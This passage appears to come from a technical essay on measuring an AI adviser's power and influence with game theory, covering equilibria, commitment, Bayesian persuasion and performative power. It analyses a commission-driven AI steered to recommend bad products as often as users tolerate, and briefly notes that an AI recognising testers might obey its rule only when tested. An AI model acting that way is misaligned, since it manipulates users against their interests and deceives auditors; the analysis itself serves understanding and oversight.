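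| Literal | Says "buy" only for good products | Buys after "buy" | +1 | 0.3 |
| Ignored | Uses the words too loosely for them to be worth following | Never buys | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted | Says "buy" only for bad products | Buys after "don't" | −1 | 0.3 |

The fourth column gives the effect of a post-policy intervention that forces the AI to say one word or the other.

A person who knows the inverted code does as well with it as with plain English, and neither side gains by abandoning it alone. If the AI went back to the literal meaning while the person still used the inverted one, the person would buy every bad product and no good ones, for an average payoff of −0.7.

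No equilibrium gives any other effect. If the person is more likely to buy after "buy", the AI does best by saying "buy" only for good products, and the person should then always follow the advice. If the person is more likely to buy after "don't", the same reasoning leads to the inverted code. If the person is equally likely to buy after either, that chance must be zero, for the same reason as with the AI that works for commission.

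How much the disagreement between equilibria matters depends on the question. If the alternative is no AI and the outcome is a sale, the AI's power is 0.3 in both the literal and the inverted equilibrium, because the person buys every good product in both. Swapping the two words changes the effect of each message but not the adviser's overall effect. Only the ignored equilibrium differs, with a power of 0.

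Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, found a similar pattern in a model of two firms that enter and leave a market. They searched more than 100 million settings and found several equilibria in about 3% of them. Nearly all of those settings had one unstable equilibrium that was symmetric between the firms and two stable ones that were mirror images of each other. An equilibrium is stable here if repeated small adjustments lead back to it. The market had two firms exactly as often in one stable equilibrium as in the other, but the share of time that a particular firm was active differed between them by a median of 0.81.

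### The job-market game

Hammond and colleagues answer a question about a game with a set of values, one for each rational outcome:

P(x after change I) = { P^π(x after change I) : π is a rational outcome of the game after I }

If the change is post-policy, the rational outcomes are those of the original game. The set may contain one value, several or none.

The main example is the job-market game from the previous section. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Workers gain 5 from a job, but going to university makes hard workers lose 1 and lazy workers lose 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard worker. The game has three families of equilibria. The last column shows how much a degree changes the chance that the system hires a worker.

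| Equilibrium | Hiring system | Worker's average payoff | Effect of a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | Hires everyone without a degree; would hire a graduate with any probability from 0 to 1 | 5 | −1 to 0 |
| Half of the hard-working study, and none of the lazy | Hires all graduates and 4/5 of the others | 4 | +0.2 |
| Everyone studies | Hires all graduates; would hire a non-graduate with any probability from 0 to 3/5 | 3.5 | +0.4 to +1 |

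The ranges arise because any treatment of people the system never meets is consistent with best response, as long as it doesn't give workers a reason to change their choice. When nobody studies, even a system certain to hire graduates gives workers no reason to study, since they would pay for university and get the same job they would have got without it.

Suppose somebody secretly sends a random worker to university. In the family of equilibria where nobody studies, the system would hire a graduate with some probability q, so the worker's average payoff is 5q − 1.5. In the other two families, the system hires the worker and the payoff is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues' description of the equilibria allows every q from 0 to 1, so the full answer is the interval from −1.5 to 3.5, but they list only its two endpoints.

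The interval is the same for the counterfactual question of how a worker who did not go to university would have fared had somebody secretly sent them. Knowing that the worker did not go rules out the equilibrium in which everyone studies. If only some hard workers study, a worker without a degree is lazy with probability 2/3, so the answer is 5 − 5/3, or about 3.33. If nobody studies, the answer is again 5q − 1.5. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer.

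Other questions about the same game have a narrow range of answers. If we only observe that a worker is at university, their average payoff is 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows it, a degree gives no information about character, so the system hires everyone and the average payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. But the question of how workers fare if we observe them choosing by such a lottery has no answer, because workers don't follow that rule in any equilibrium.

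To measure influence from these sets, the modeller has to subtract values from the same equilibrium. Secretly sending a random worker to university changes their average payoff by between −6.5 and −1.5 if nobody studies, by −0.5 if some do and by 0 if everyone does. Subtracting values from different equilibria could also give a change of −1, which occurs in no equilibrium.

### What carries over to the counterfactual world

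Suppose the shared-goal AI says "buy" and the person buys. Only the literal equilibrium fits this observation. If an engineer had made the AI say "don't" instead, the decision rules would have stayed the same, so the person would not have bought.

A pre-policy change is harder, because the agents choose their rules again. Suppose everyone had known the stakes were twice as high, with +2 for a good product and −2 for a bad one. Would the person still have bought this product, which we know to be good?

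Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to answer. Under the simplicity principle, the modeller recomputes every decision rule and ignores which equilibrium held in the actual world, so all three meanings are possible again. The person buys the good product under the literal and inverted codes but not if they ignore the advice, so the answer is "1 or 0". Under the closest possible world principle, the modeller keeps whatever the change cannot affect. Doubling the stakes does not change the set of equilibria, so the literal code still holds and the answer is 1.

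Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm that works through groups of mutually dependent rules in causal order and keeps a group's actual rules if the set of rational responses is the same before and after the change. Keeping only the rules outside the causal reach of the change would not be enough, because the person's rule depends on the payoffs in general, even though this particular change to them makes no difference to it. Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle in the rest of their paper, partly because it is closer to earlier work.

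Keeping what the change cannot affect uses more of the evidence, but the test is all or nothing. Suppose the chance of a good product falls from 0.3 to 0.29. The literal code works as well as before. The only difference is in the ignored equilibrium, where the limit on how informative the AI can be before the person starts to listen shifts slightly. That shift changes the set of equilibria, so the modeller would have to discard the literal code, even though few shoppers would notice the fall from 0.3 to 0.29.

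According to *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020), economists often make the bolder assumption that the equilibrium in their data would also hold after the policy change they are studying. Many of those changes are small, such as 10–15% in a policy variable. The assumption is riskier when a company replaces one AI with another that has different goals.

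Blevins and Jeong tested how much uncertainty remains even when the modeller knows the current equilibrium. They added an entry subsidy to 10,000 settings with several equilibria. A small subsidy left several equilibria in 86% of the settings, and a subsidy four times as large left several in 53%. Where at least two stable equilibria remained, the median difference between predictions of how often a particular firm would be active was about 0.8.

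### Narrowing the answer, and the costs

A cautious modeller can report only the lowest and highest values, which are −1 and +1 for the effect of "buy". A single pair of agents can produce only −1, 0 or +1, but the average across a population can take any value in that range because different customers may have settled on different meanings. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, allow for this by letting any mixture of equilibria occur. They also distinguish what could happen from what must happen. Suppose a regulator ensures that "buy" has its literal meaning for a quarter of customers. An effect of +1 could then arise for all customers but must arise for only 25% of them, so the average effect lies between 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and 1 and could be positive or negative.

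Kline and Tamer also let the modeller assume less about people's reasoning after the change than before it, since people in a new situation may not have reached a Nash equilibrium. These weaker assumptions suit a newly launched AI, but they will usually widen the bounds further.

Some claims hold in every equilibrium, so the modeller can make them without choosing an equilibrium. In the shared-goal game, the person never buys a bad product and does at least as well as they would with no AI. In the job-market game, secretly sending a random worker to university never raises that worker's average payoff. Such claims tend to establish the direction of an effect rather than its size. A single odd equilibrium can also make a useful claim false. In the shared-goal game, the claim that saying "buy" never makes a purchase less likely fails only because of the equilibrium with the inverted code.

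The modeller can also put a probability on each equilibrium and report the average, as Hammond and colleagues do for insurance customers. With 0.9 on the literal code, 0.08 on ignored advice and 0.02 on the inverted code, the expected effect of "buy" is 0.88. Equal probabilities give 0, the same as for an AI that everybody ignores, even though the message determines the purchase in two of the three equilibria. The modeller should therefore publish the separate values along with the average. Equal probabilities can also be ambiguous. In the job-market game, they could mean a third for each family of equilibria, or an even spread over all the individual equilibria, which would give no weight to the family in which some workers study, because it contains a single equilibrium.

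Game theorists often prefer to rule out implausible equilibria by assuming more about how agents reason. Subgame perfection is one such assumption, but it rules out no equilibria in the shared-goal or job-market game, because each side's rule depends on the other's and neither game has a smaller part that the modeller can solve separately.

Trembling-hand perfection assumes that agents occasionally make mistakes. The modeller gives every action a small minimum probability, finds an equilibrium, and lets the minimum shrink towards zero. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of at least one such sequence. Hammond and colleagues show that this can settle a choice that subgame perfection leaves open. In their warehouse example, if the second robot patrols only after a quick move, the first robot gets 2 at either speed. If the second robot might do the opposite by mistake,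 the first robot gets slightly more than 2 by moving quickly and slightly less by moving slowly, so it moves quickly.

In the job-market game, however, trembles don't narrow the interval from −1.5 to 3.5. Consider the case where no worker means to study but a few end up at university by mistake. The firm should hire a graduate if the chance that they are hard-working is above 1/3 and reject them if it is below. If lazy workers make the mistake exactly twice as often as hard-working ones, the chance is 1/3 and any hiring probability q is a best response. An equilibrium needs only one suitable sequence of mistakes to survive, so every value of q survives. The equilibrium in which the person ignores the AI's advice also survives in the shared-goal game, because if the person's accidental purchases are equally common after both words, the AI still has no reason to prefer either word.

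Economists sometimes select the equilibrium that is better for everybody. This would exclude the equilibrium in which advice is ignored, but it could not choose between the literal and inverted codes, because each is worth 0.3. Canen and Song (2019), in *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, warn that focusing on a chosen subset of equilibria can be hard to justify. When several sets of model parameters fit the data equally well, they propose favouring the sets whose predictions are more robust to small changes in how the equilibrium is selected.

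Records of behaviour can show which equilibrium is being played when assumptions about reasoning cannot. In the shared-goal game, one deliberate purchase after "buy" is enough to establish the literal code. But records don't cover situations that have never arisen. If nobody studies, hiring data can't reveal q, the probability that a graduate gets an offer. Because the firm uses an automated system, the modeller can instead submit an invented graduate's application many times and count the offers. If the system always rejects it, q is 0 and a worker secretly sent to university gets −1.5 on average.

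The modeller must also use the records when solving the game. Blevins and Jeong generated 500 data sets from a stable equilibrium and tried to recover the firms' payoffs. A method that assumed a unique equilibrium and began its search by treating the firms alike found the wrong equilibrium every time, while one that began from the observed frequencies of the firms' choices found the right equilibrium in 99.6% of cases. A solver for the shared-goal game that begins by treating "buy" and "don't" alike could similarly settle on the equilibrium in which the person ignores the advice, leading the modeller to report that the AI has no power.

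Finally, the modeller can describe how the two sides learn. Suppose the person starts out slightly more likely to buy when the AI says "buy", as an English speaker probably would. If the AI adjusts first, it says "buy" for good products only, the person learns to follow it, and they reach the literal code. Suppose instead that the AI starts by saying "buy" for every good product and 60% of bad ones, and that the person adjusts first. After "buy", the chance of a good product is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.42), or about 0.42, so the person stops buying. The AI then gets the same payoff whatever it says, so it has no reason to improve. A learning model gives a single answer, but the modeller has to defend the starting point, the order of adjustment and the learning rule. A developer who trained the AI may know how the AI starts and learns, but not how the person does.

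### Choosing the equilibrium as a form of power

In the job-market game, the firm's average payoff is 0.5 in all three families of equilibria. When nobody or everybody studies, it hires all workers and gets half of 3 minus half of 2. When some study, it gets 3 for each hard-working graduate, a quarter of all workers, and loses 1/3 on average for each of the others, which gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Workers get an average of 5 when nobody studies, 4 when some do and 3.5 when everyone does. If the firm could move everyone from the first equilibrium to the last, it would raise the probability that a worker goes to university from 0 to 1, which is a power of 1 on Dahl's measure. This would lower the average worker's payoff by 1.5 without lastingly reducing the firm's own.

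Philosophers and game theorists have studied how people settle on one equilibrium among several. David Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, gives the example of the lantern signals for Paul Revere's ride, with one lantern if the British approached by land and two if they approached by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, as long as both the sender and the receiver expected it. Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and that a suggestion can be enough to make one stand out. He describes a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority, but the drivers follow his directions because they need a common source of directions to clear the jam. Unlike Dahl's man on the street corner, who orders drivers to do what they would do anyway, the bystander changes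 who goes first.

An AI does not have power merely because it benefits from the equilibrium that happens to hold. If it did nothing to bring that equilibrium about, it is like Dahl's chameleon senator, who is always on the winning side without influencing anyone. Usually, neither agent can change an equilibrium by acting alone. If the firm secretly began rejecting people without degrees while nobody was studying, it would reject everyone and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to −0.5. To select an equilibrium, someone has to change both sides' expectations together, for example by making a public announcement or, as with commitment, by fixing a policy first.

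Dahl's comparison can be extended to cover this. Let a be an action that might affect which equilibrium holds, and a′ the alternative. The power over outcome x that comes from selecting the equilibrium is

M = Σ_e [P(e | do(a)) − P(e | do(a′))] × P(x | e)

where the sum runs over the equilibria e. Suppose that the developer of the shared-goal AI can publish a guide to what its advice means. This raises the probability of the literal code from 0.6 to 0.95, and people otherwise ignore the advice. Since a sale has probability 0.3 under the literal code and 0 if people ignore the AI, the guide gives the developer a power of 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 over sales. A guide that moved people from the literal to the inverted code would give no power over sales, but it would reverse the effect of every message.

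An agent that can select the equilibrium can help the person it influences, as the guide does. *Attaining Human`s Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) studies how pre-policy interventions could steer the agents' choice of policies towards outcomes that humans want. When interests conflict, whoever selects the equilibrium determines who gains. In Blevins and Jeong's symmetric markets, total profits were the same in both stable equilibria, but each firm was much better off in the one that favoured it.

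The game's payoffs do not determine the probabilities P(e | do(a)), so the modeller would need to estimate them from evidence of how announcements, defaults or past experience change what people expect. An experiment that gives the guide to only some customers could provide such evidence.

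## When the AI commits to a policy in advance

One way to select an equilibrium is to use a Stackelberg model, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses a best response. In the standard example, two firms decide how much to produce. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that a firm can gain a lot by committing to a quantity before its rival moves. The leader must be unable to back out, and the follower must see the commitment before choosing.

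A company that deploys an AI is well placed to commit first, because it can set the AI's decision rule once and apply it to every customer. In a causal game, this commitment is a pre-policy intervention on the AI's rule. The modeller fixes the rule's mechanism variable, which deletes the arrows into it, including the one from the person's decision rule. The two rules then no longer form a loop, so the modeller can solve the game in order, first finding the person's best response to each rule the AI might commit to, and then the rule that serves the AI best given those responses.

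*Attaining Human`s Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* gives a household example. A robot can cook or help take out the trash, and a person can work with the robot or get outside help. In one equilibrium, the robot cooks, the person gets outside help, and each receives a payoff of 1. In the other, they take out the trash together and each receives 2. If the designers commit the robot to helping with the trash before the person decides, the person does best to join in. The paper measures this commitment's effect as the change in the probability of an outcome, averaged over the equilibria before and after. If the two equilibria were equally likely at first, the commitment raises the probability of working together from 0.5 to 1, an effect of 0.5.

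### Committing to a worse action

The robot commits to something it would do in one of the equilibria anyway. A leader can also gain by committing to an action it would otherwise never take. Mishra and colleagues use an example from Letchford and Conitzer. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
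| **Leader: bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top gives the leader 1 more than bottom whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower therefore expects top and chooses left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. Just announcing bottom would not work because, as Conitzer explains for a similar game, the leader would want to go back to top after the follower had moved, and the follower would expect this.

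The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. Let p be the probability of top. The follower gets p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so right is a best response as long as p is at most 2/3. The leader then gets

4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about 3.67.

| Leader's policy | Follower's response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
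| No commitment | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Commits to bottom | Right | 3 | 2 |
| Commits to top half the time | Right | 3.5 | 1 |
| Commits to top two-thirds of the time | Right (indifferent) | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Commits to bottom in secret | Left | 1 | 0 |

Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in the last case as 2, but their payoff table lists 1 for bottom against left. A secret commitment is worse for the leader than no commitment here, because the leader gives up the better action and the follower doesn't respond.

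The follower must see the odds but not the result of the draw. If they could see the result, they would choose left whenever it was top, and the leader would earn only 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 2.33 from the 2/3 mixture.

For larger games, the modeller can take each of the follower's actions in turn, find the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response, and pick the best result. Conitzer notes that each of these searches is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria. An AI's power can therefore be easier to compute when the AI leads than when both sides choose at once.

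### When it pays to lead

Committing to a single action can hurt the leader. For example, a player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to paper. In a two-player game, committing to the right mixture of actions does not hurt, because the leader can always choose the rule it would have used in its favourite equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium action is still a best response to that rule, so the leader does at least as well as in that equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the leader gains nothing by committing.

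This argument assumes that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader prefers. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version without this assumption. The whole set of payoffs the leader might get by committing is at least as high as the set it might get from Nash equilibria, or from correlated equilibria, in which the players act on signals from a shared random draw.

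The assumption about ties often makes almost no difference. If the follower above chose left when indifferent, the leader could commit to top with probability 0.66 instead of 2/3 and get 3.66. But sometimes the leader has no way to break the tie. Suppose an AI earns a commission on one of two brands that are identical for the shopper in every respect, including price. No honest information about the brands gives the shopper a reason to prefer either, so the brand that pays the commission could get anywhere from none to all of the sales, whether or not the AI commits to a policy in advance.

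Von Stengel and Zamir also find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. An AI adviser with a million customers can still be modelled as playing a million separate games, each with one leader and one follower, if the customers do not affect one another. That assumption is reasonable for people buying kettles, but less so for drivers following a navigation app, who get in each other's way.

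### The adviser commits

Without commitment, the adviser that works for commission sells nothing in any equilibrium. Now let the company commit it to a rule: say "buy" for every good product and for a fraction β of the bad ones. After hearing "buy", the person believes the product is good with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7β)

Buying is worthwhile if this is at least one half, so β can be at most 3/7. At β = 3/7 the person is indifferent. If they buy when indifferent, the probability of a sale is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

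No other rule leads to more purchases. The person buys only when the product is at least as likely to be good as bad, so at least half of the products bought must be good. Good products make up 0.3 of the total, so purchases cannot exceed 0.6 of the total.

The calculation comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which examines whether someone can persuade a rational listener on average when the listener knows exactly how the persuader selects the evidence. In its main example, a prosecutor and a judge both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to conduct, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result truthfully. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals everything. The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates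 the guilty and also incriminates 3/7 of the innocent, so the judge convicts 60% of the time.

Bayes' rule requires only that the listener's beliefs after the message average to their starting belief. In the adviser example, the person ends up with a belief of 0.5 six times in ten and 0 four times in ten, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The company gains by lowering the belief after "buy" to the minimum at which the person still buys, because a higher belief would not make them any more likely to buy.

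The committed AI's power over sales is 0.6 compared with either no AI or the same AI without commitment. Compared with an honest AI, it is 0.3, and all of those extra sales are of bad products. Honest advice would give the person an average payoff of 0.3, but the losses from the extra sales cancel that gain. Their average payoff is therefore 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as with no adviser.

A small error can lose the company all its sales. If β rises from 3/7 (about 0.43) to 0.44, a person who responds optimally stops buying altogether. The company can also misjudge what people want. If they lose 1.2 from a bad product instead of 1, they buy only when β is at most 0.3/(0.7 × 1.2), or about 0.36, so a company that committed to 3/7 would sell nothing. A company that is unsure what its customers want would do well to recommend bad products less often than the formula allows.

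### Making the commitment credible

Once people follow its advice, the company would still earn more by recommending everything, so customers need some reason to think it is keeping to its rule.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies what happens when the audience is only partly sure that the sender will follow its announced policy. In its example, a less credible central bank has less influence on a firm's investment, because the firm no longer takes its reports at face value. The AI adviser can be modelled similarly. With probability x its message follows the published rule, and otherwise it says "buy" to make the sale. Customers know x but cannot tell which case they are in. They follow the advice only if the overall share of bad products recommended, xβ + (1 − x), is at most 3/7, where β is the share recommended under the rule.

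| Chance that the rule binds (x) | Most bad products the published rule can recommend (β) | Highest probability of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| 4/7, about 0.57 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Below 4/7 | None works | 0 |

The company can make up for some distrust by publishing a stricter rule. At x = 4/7, the published rule has to be completely honest, and all the bad products sold come from breaches. Below that, breaches are too common for the company to persuade the customer with any rule. The threshold is the same for the customer who was unsure whether the adviser was honest.

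Publishing the rule tells people what it is, but doesn't commit a company that can rewrite the AI tomorrow. A contract or a regulator can raise x by making it cost the company more to break the rule than it earns by doing so. For example, if an improper "buy" recommendation earns one commission and auditors check one recommendation in fifty, the fine has to be at least fifty commissions.

Running many identical copies of the AI also makes its promise easier to check. A promise to recommend 3/7 of bad products is hard to verify in a single conversation, since one bad recommendation is consistent with the rule. But if every customer deals with the same policy, testers can estimate it. Out of 100 products they know to be bad, the AI should recommend about 43. If the company had raised the rate to 60%, the expected count would be 60, more than three standard deviations too high. A human salesperson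 with a private coin could not offer this sort of evidence. The test assumes that the AI treats testers like customers, and an AI that could recognise testers might follow the rule only during tests.

Reputation can do the work of a fine. Suppose the company values each month's sales at δ times the previous month's. Keeping to the rule brings in 0.6 per customer every month. Recommending everything brings in 1 until customers find out, and nothing afterwards. If they find out after k months, honesty about the rule pays when

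δ^k ≥ 0.4

If discovery takes one month, δ needs to be only 0.4, but if it takes ten, δ has to be about 0.91. Millions of users comparing their experiences shorten k, the time to discovery, so a large platform may be more believable than a small one. A company that expects to close or be sold within the year has much less to lose from being discovered.

Persuasion is also possible without commitment. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, model a sender who privately gathers evidence and then chooses which of it to disclose. The receiver can verify whatever the sender shows, but does not know how many experiments the sender was able to run, and so cannot tell whether anything is missing. Arieli and Stewart prove that under general conditions the sender can still do as well as with full commitment. Their model does not cover the adviser that only says "buy",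 because the customer cannot verify that advice. An AI that chooses which real test results to show customers is much closer to the model. A modeller should therefore be slow to conclude that an AI has no power just because nobody has bound it to a rule.

### Performative power

So far the person's response has come from assumed payoffs. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner propose measuring it directly, in *Performative Power* (2022). They define a firm's performative power as the most it can change what its participants do, on average, by changing its algorithm:

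P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of participants and F is the set of changes the firm could make. z(u) is what participant u does now, z_f(u) is what they would do after change f, and dist is a chosen measure of how different the two are. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a platform that influences traffic by publishing traffic predictions. It notes that investigators can apply the measure beforehand, to see whether a platform could plausibly cause some change, or afterwards, to quantify the effect of something it has done.

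For the adviser, let z be 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. If the company currently has an uncommitted AI that sells nothing, and F contains every rule the company could commit to, its performative power is 0.6. If it currently has an honest AI, and F contains only a secret switch to saying "buy" every time, its performative power is 0.7, because the 70% of customers who would have heard "don't" now buy. If the switch is open, performative power is 0.3, while Dahl's measure gives −0.3. Performative power ignores the direction of the change, so a firm can score highly for driving its customers away.

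Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly can have considerable performative power, depending on how willing participants are to change in response, and that it has the most when it can personalise its decisions to individual users. With competition, two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to reduce this power to zero. In the adviser example, suppose two companies commit to rules and each shopper uses the better adviser. Either company can win all the customers by recommending slightly fewer bad products than its rival, and this continues until both are honest. If one company then raised its β, its customers would switch to the other, get the same advice as before and make the same purchases. Neither company therefore has any performative power on its own, although together they still produce sales of 0.3 that would not happen without an adviser.

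The measure needs no assumptions about what people want, which is its main attraction for a regulator. But a figure for one set of changes does not predict the response to another. The measure is also hard to estimate, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the change. In the e-book trial by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored title with the persuasive chatbot and 26.8% with the neutral one, so at least 34.4% of people would choose differently depending on which chatbot they used. If the persuasive chatbot also put off some people who would have chosen a sponsored title with the neutral one, the figure could be as high as 61.2 + 26.8 = 88%.

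### A helper that the opponent knows about

An AI can also change someone's behaviour without communicating with them. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study AIs that advise a "defender" in conflict with an "attacker". Their main theorem is that, in zero-sum games that are hard to solve, public advice that always lets the defender work out an optimal strategy also lets the attacker work one out. They also find that in games that are not zero-sum, a competent, well-meaning AI can leave the defender worse off even when its advice is private.

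In the example, the world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses left or right at the same time. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| | Attacker: left | Attacker: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct guess** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **No guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Wrong guess** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too dangerous, so the defender declines, the attacker chooses right and the defender gets 3. With an AI that knows the state, the defender always does better by guessing, and the AI always does better by telling the defender the state. The attacker knows this and chooses left, so the defender gets 2.

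The first two rows are almost the same as the leader's game above. The defender's ignorance had worked as a commitment to the second row, and the AI removes that commitment. If the attacker did not know about the AI, the defender would get 4, which is 1 more than without the AI. Because the attacker does know, the defender gets 1 less than without it. On Dahl's measure, the AI's known presence has a power of 1 over the attacker's choice of left.

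Mattsson and colleagues point out that the defender would get 3 again if the AI could commit to silence. The AI could do better by committing to reveal the state half the time, without the attacker learning when. The attacker would then be indifferent, and if they still chose right, the defender would average 3.5.

The loss can be larger when the advice is public. In a second example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who cannot tell which makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If the defender is strong, a helper that can prove it will always do so, because the proof deters any attack and raises the payoff to 3. But then an attacker who sees no proof infers that the defender is weak and makes a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. To avoid this, the helper would again have to commit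 in advance to saying nothing, and it would be tempted to break that commitment whenever the defender was strong.

### Whether a follower who gains is under the leader's power

When the leader in the two-by-two game commits to playing bottom, the follower's payoff rises from 1 to 2. The follower knows the policy, chooses freely and is happy with the result, so it sounds odd to say they are under anyone's power.

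Dahl's definition does not make an exception for them. His student Jones also responds optimally when he reads the book to avoid failing, and the drivers whom the policeman directs may well get home sooner. A follower who responds optimally does as well as possible given the leader's policy, but may still gain or lose compared with some other policy. In the two-by-two game, the leader's power over the choice of right is 1 whether it commits to bottom, to an even mixture or to playing top two-thirds of the time. The follower responds optimally in all three cases, but compared with no commitment, the follower gains 1 in the first, breaks even in the second and loses 1/3 in the last.

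The objection is partly right about the limits of influence. A person who knows the adviser's rule and can ignore its advice without penalty never does worse, on average, than they would with no adviser. This is why the company can't push sales above 0.6. The follower in the two-by-two game lacks this protection because the leader's action directly affects the follower's payoff, whatever the follower chooses.

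Beneficial influence may well be unobjectionable, but that is a judgement about how power is used. A measure that left out welcome influence would give the company no power while its adviser was honest, even though the company could secretly switch to a different rule the next day. It makes more sense to report the follower's gain or loss beside the power figure. With the committed adviser, power over sales is 0.6 and the customer's gain is 0, compared with no AI. With the honest adviser, both are 0.3.

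## Choosing a model of how the person decides

The committed adviser has a power of 0.6 over sales if the customer works out exactly what "buy" is worth and buys whenever the odds are at least even. Few people shop like that, because some choose carelessly, which lowers the AI's power, and some trust an adviser they have reason to doubt, which raises it. The perfect reasoner is therefore neither a typical case nor a worst case.

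### Five rationality relations

Hammond and colleagues point out that a rationality relation need not describe a perfect reasoner. The table gives five rationality relations that a modeller could use for the person in the adviser example.

| Relation | Decision rules it allows | What the person does on hearing "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Those with the highest expected utility, given the AI's actual rule | Buys if the product is at least as likely to be good as bad |
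| Satisficing | Those within a margin ε of the highest expected utility | May accept a small expected loss or pass up a small gain |
| Logit (Boltzmann) choice | A single rule that makes better actions more probable | Buys more often when the odds are better |
| Level-k reasoning | Best responses to an adviser who reasons one level less deeply | Buys at level 1, ignores the advice at level 2 |
| Credulous acceptance | Best responses to an adviser who is assumed to be honest | Always buys |

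Under logit choice, the probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(λ E[U | a]) / Σ exp(λ E[U | a′])

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′ and λ is the person's sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. With sensitivity 5, the person buys a product they know to be good 99% of the time and one they know to be bad 0.7% of the time. With sensitivity 1, these figures are 73% and 27%.

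Level-k reasoning starts from level 0, which here is an adviser who tells the truth and a person who believes the adviser. An agent at any higher level best responds to the other agent one level below. A level-1 person therefore follows the advice, while a level-1 adviser who works for commission always says "buy". A level-2 person expects the adviser to always say "buy", and so ignores the advice.

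A logit chooser knows the AI's rule and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but makes mistakes when choosing an action. A credulous person has a mistaken belief about the AI and chooses the best action given that belief.

### The influence each model implies

Let the AI's influence be the probability of a sale under its best committed policy, minus the probability with no advice. Assume that the AI knows how the person decides. As before, it recommends every good product and a fraction β of the bad ones. After "buy", the product is good with probability μ = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7β), so a logit chooser buys with overall probability

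(0.3 + 0.7β) × s(2μ − 1) + 0.7(1 − β) × s(−1)

where s(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−λv)). Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, prove that a policy of this form is the best one for a sender who cares only about the sale. At sensitivity 5, the highest value is at β = 0.21, where the probability of a sale is 0.444 × 0.853 + 0.556 × 0.007 = 0.38. With no advice it is s(−0.4) = 0.12.

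| Person | Bad products the AI recommends | Sales with advice | Sales without | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 43% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Logit, sensitivity 5 | 21% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Logit, sensitivity 1 | 15% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Credulous, or level 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level 2 | Any share | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credulous, with sensitivity 5 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
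| Credulous, with sensitivity 1 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Noise weakens persuasion because the person responds less to what they learn. At even odds a perfect reasoner always buys, but a logit chooser buys only half the time. The AI therefore has to make its "buy" recommendation more convincing by recommending fewer bad products. Feng and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy for this kind of sender never reveals less to a less rational person. Noise also leads the person to buy sometimes without advice. At sensitivity 1 they do so 40% of the time, and certainty about the product would only change that to 27% if it is bad or 73% if it is good.

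Credulity strengthens persuasion because a credulous person believes "buy" every time they hear it, so Bayes' rule no longer limits how often the AI can persuade them. The last two rows of the table add noise to credulity, and the noise again lowers the influence.

The AI's advice can have an influence of only 0.01 on sales but a larger effect on which products people buy. At sensitivity 1, it raises purchases of good products by 0.065 and cuts purchases of bad ones by 0.056, which reduces the person's average loss from 0.16 to 0.04. A perfect reasoner gains nothing from the policy the AI would choose for them.

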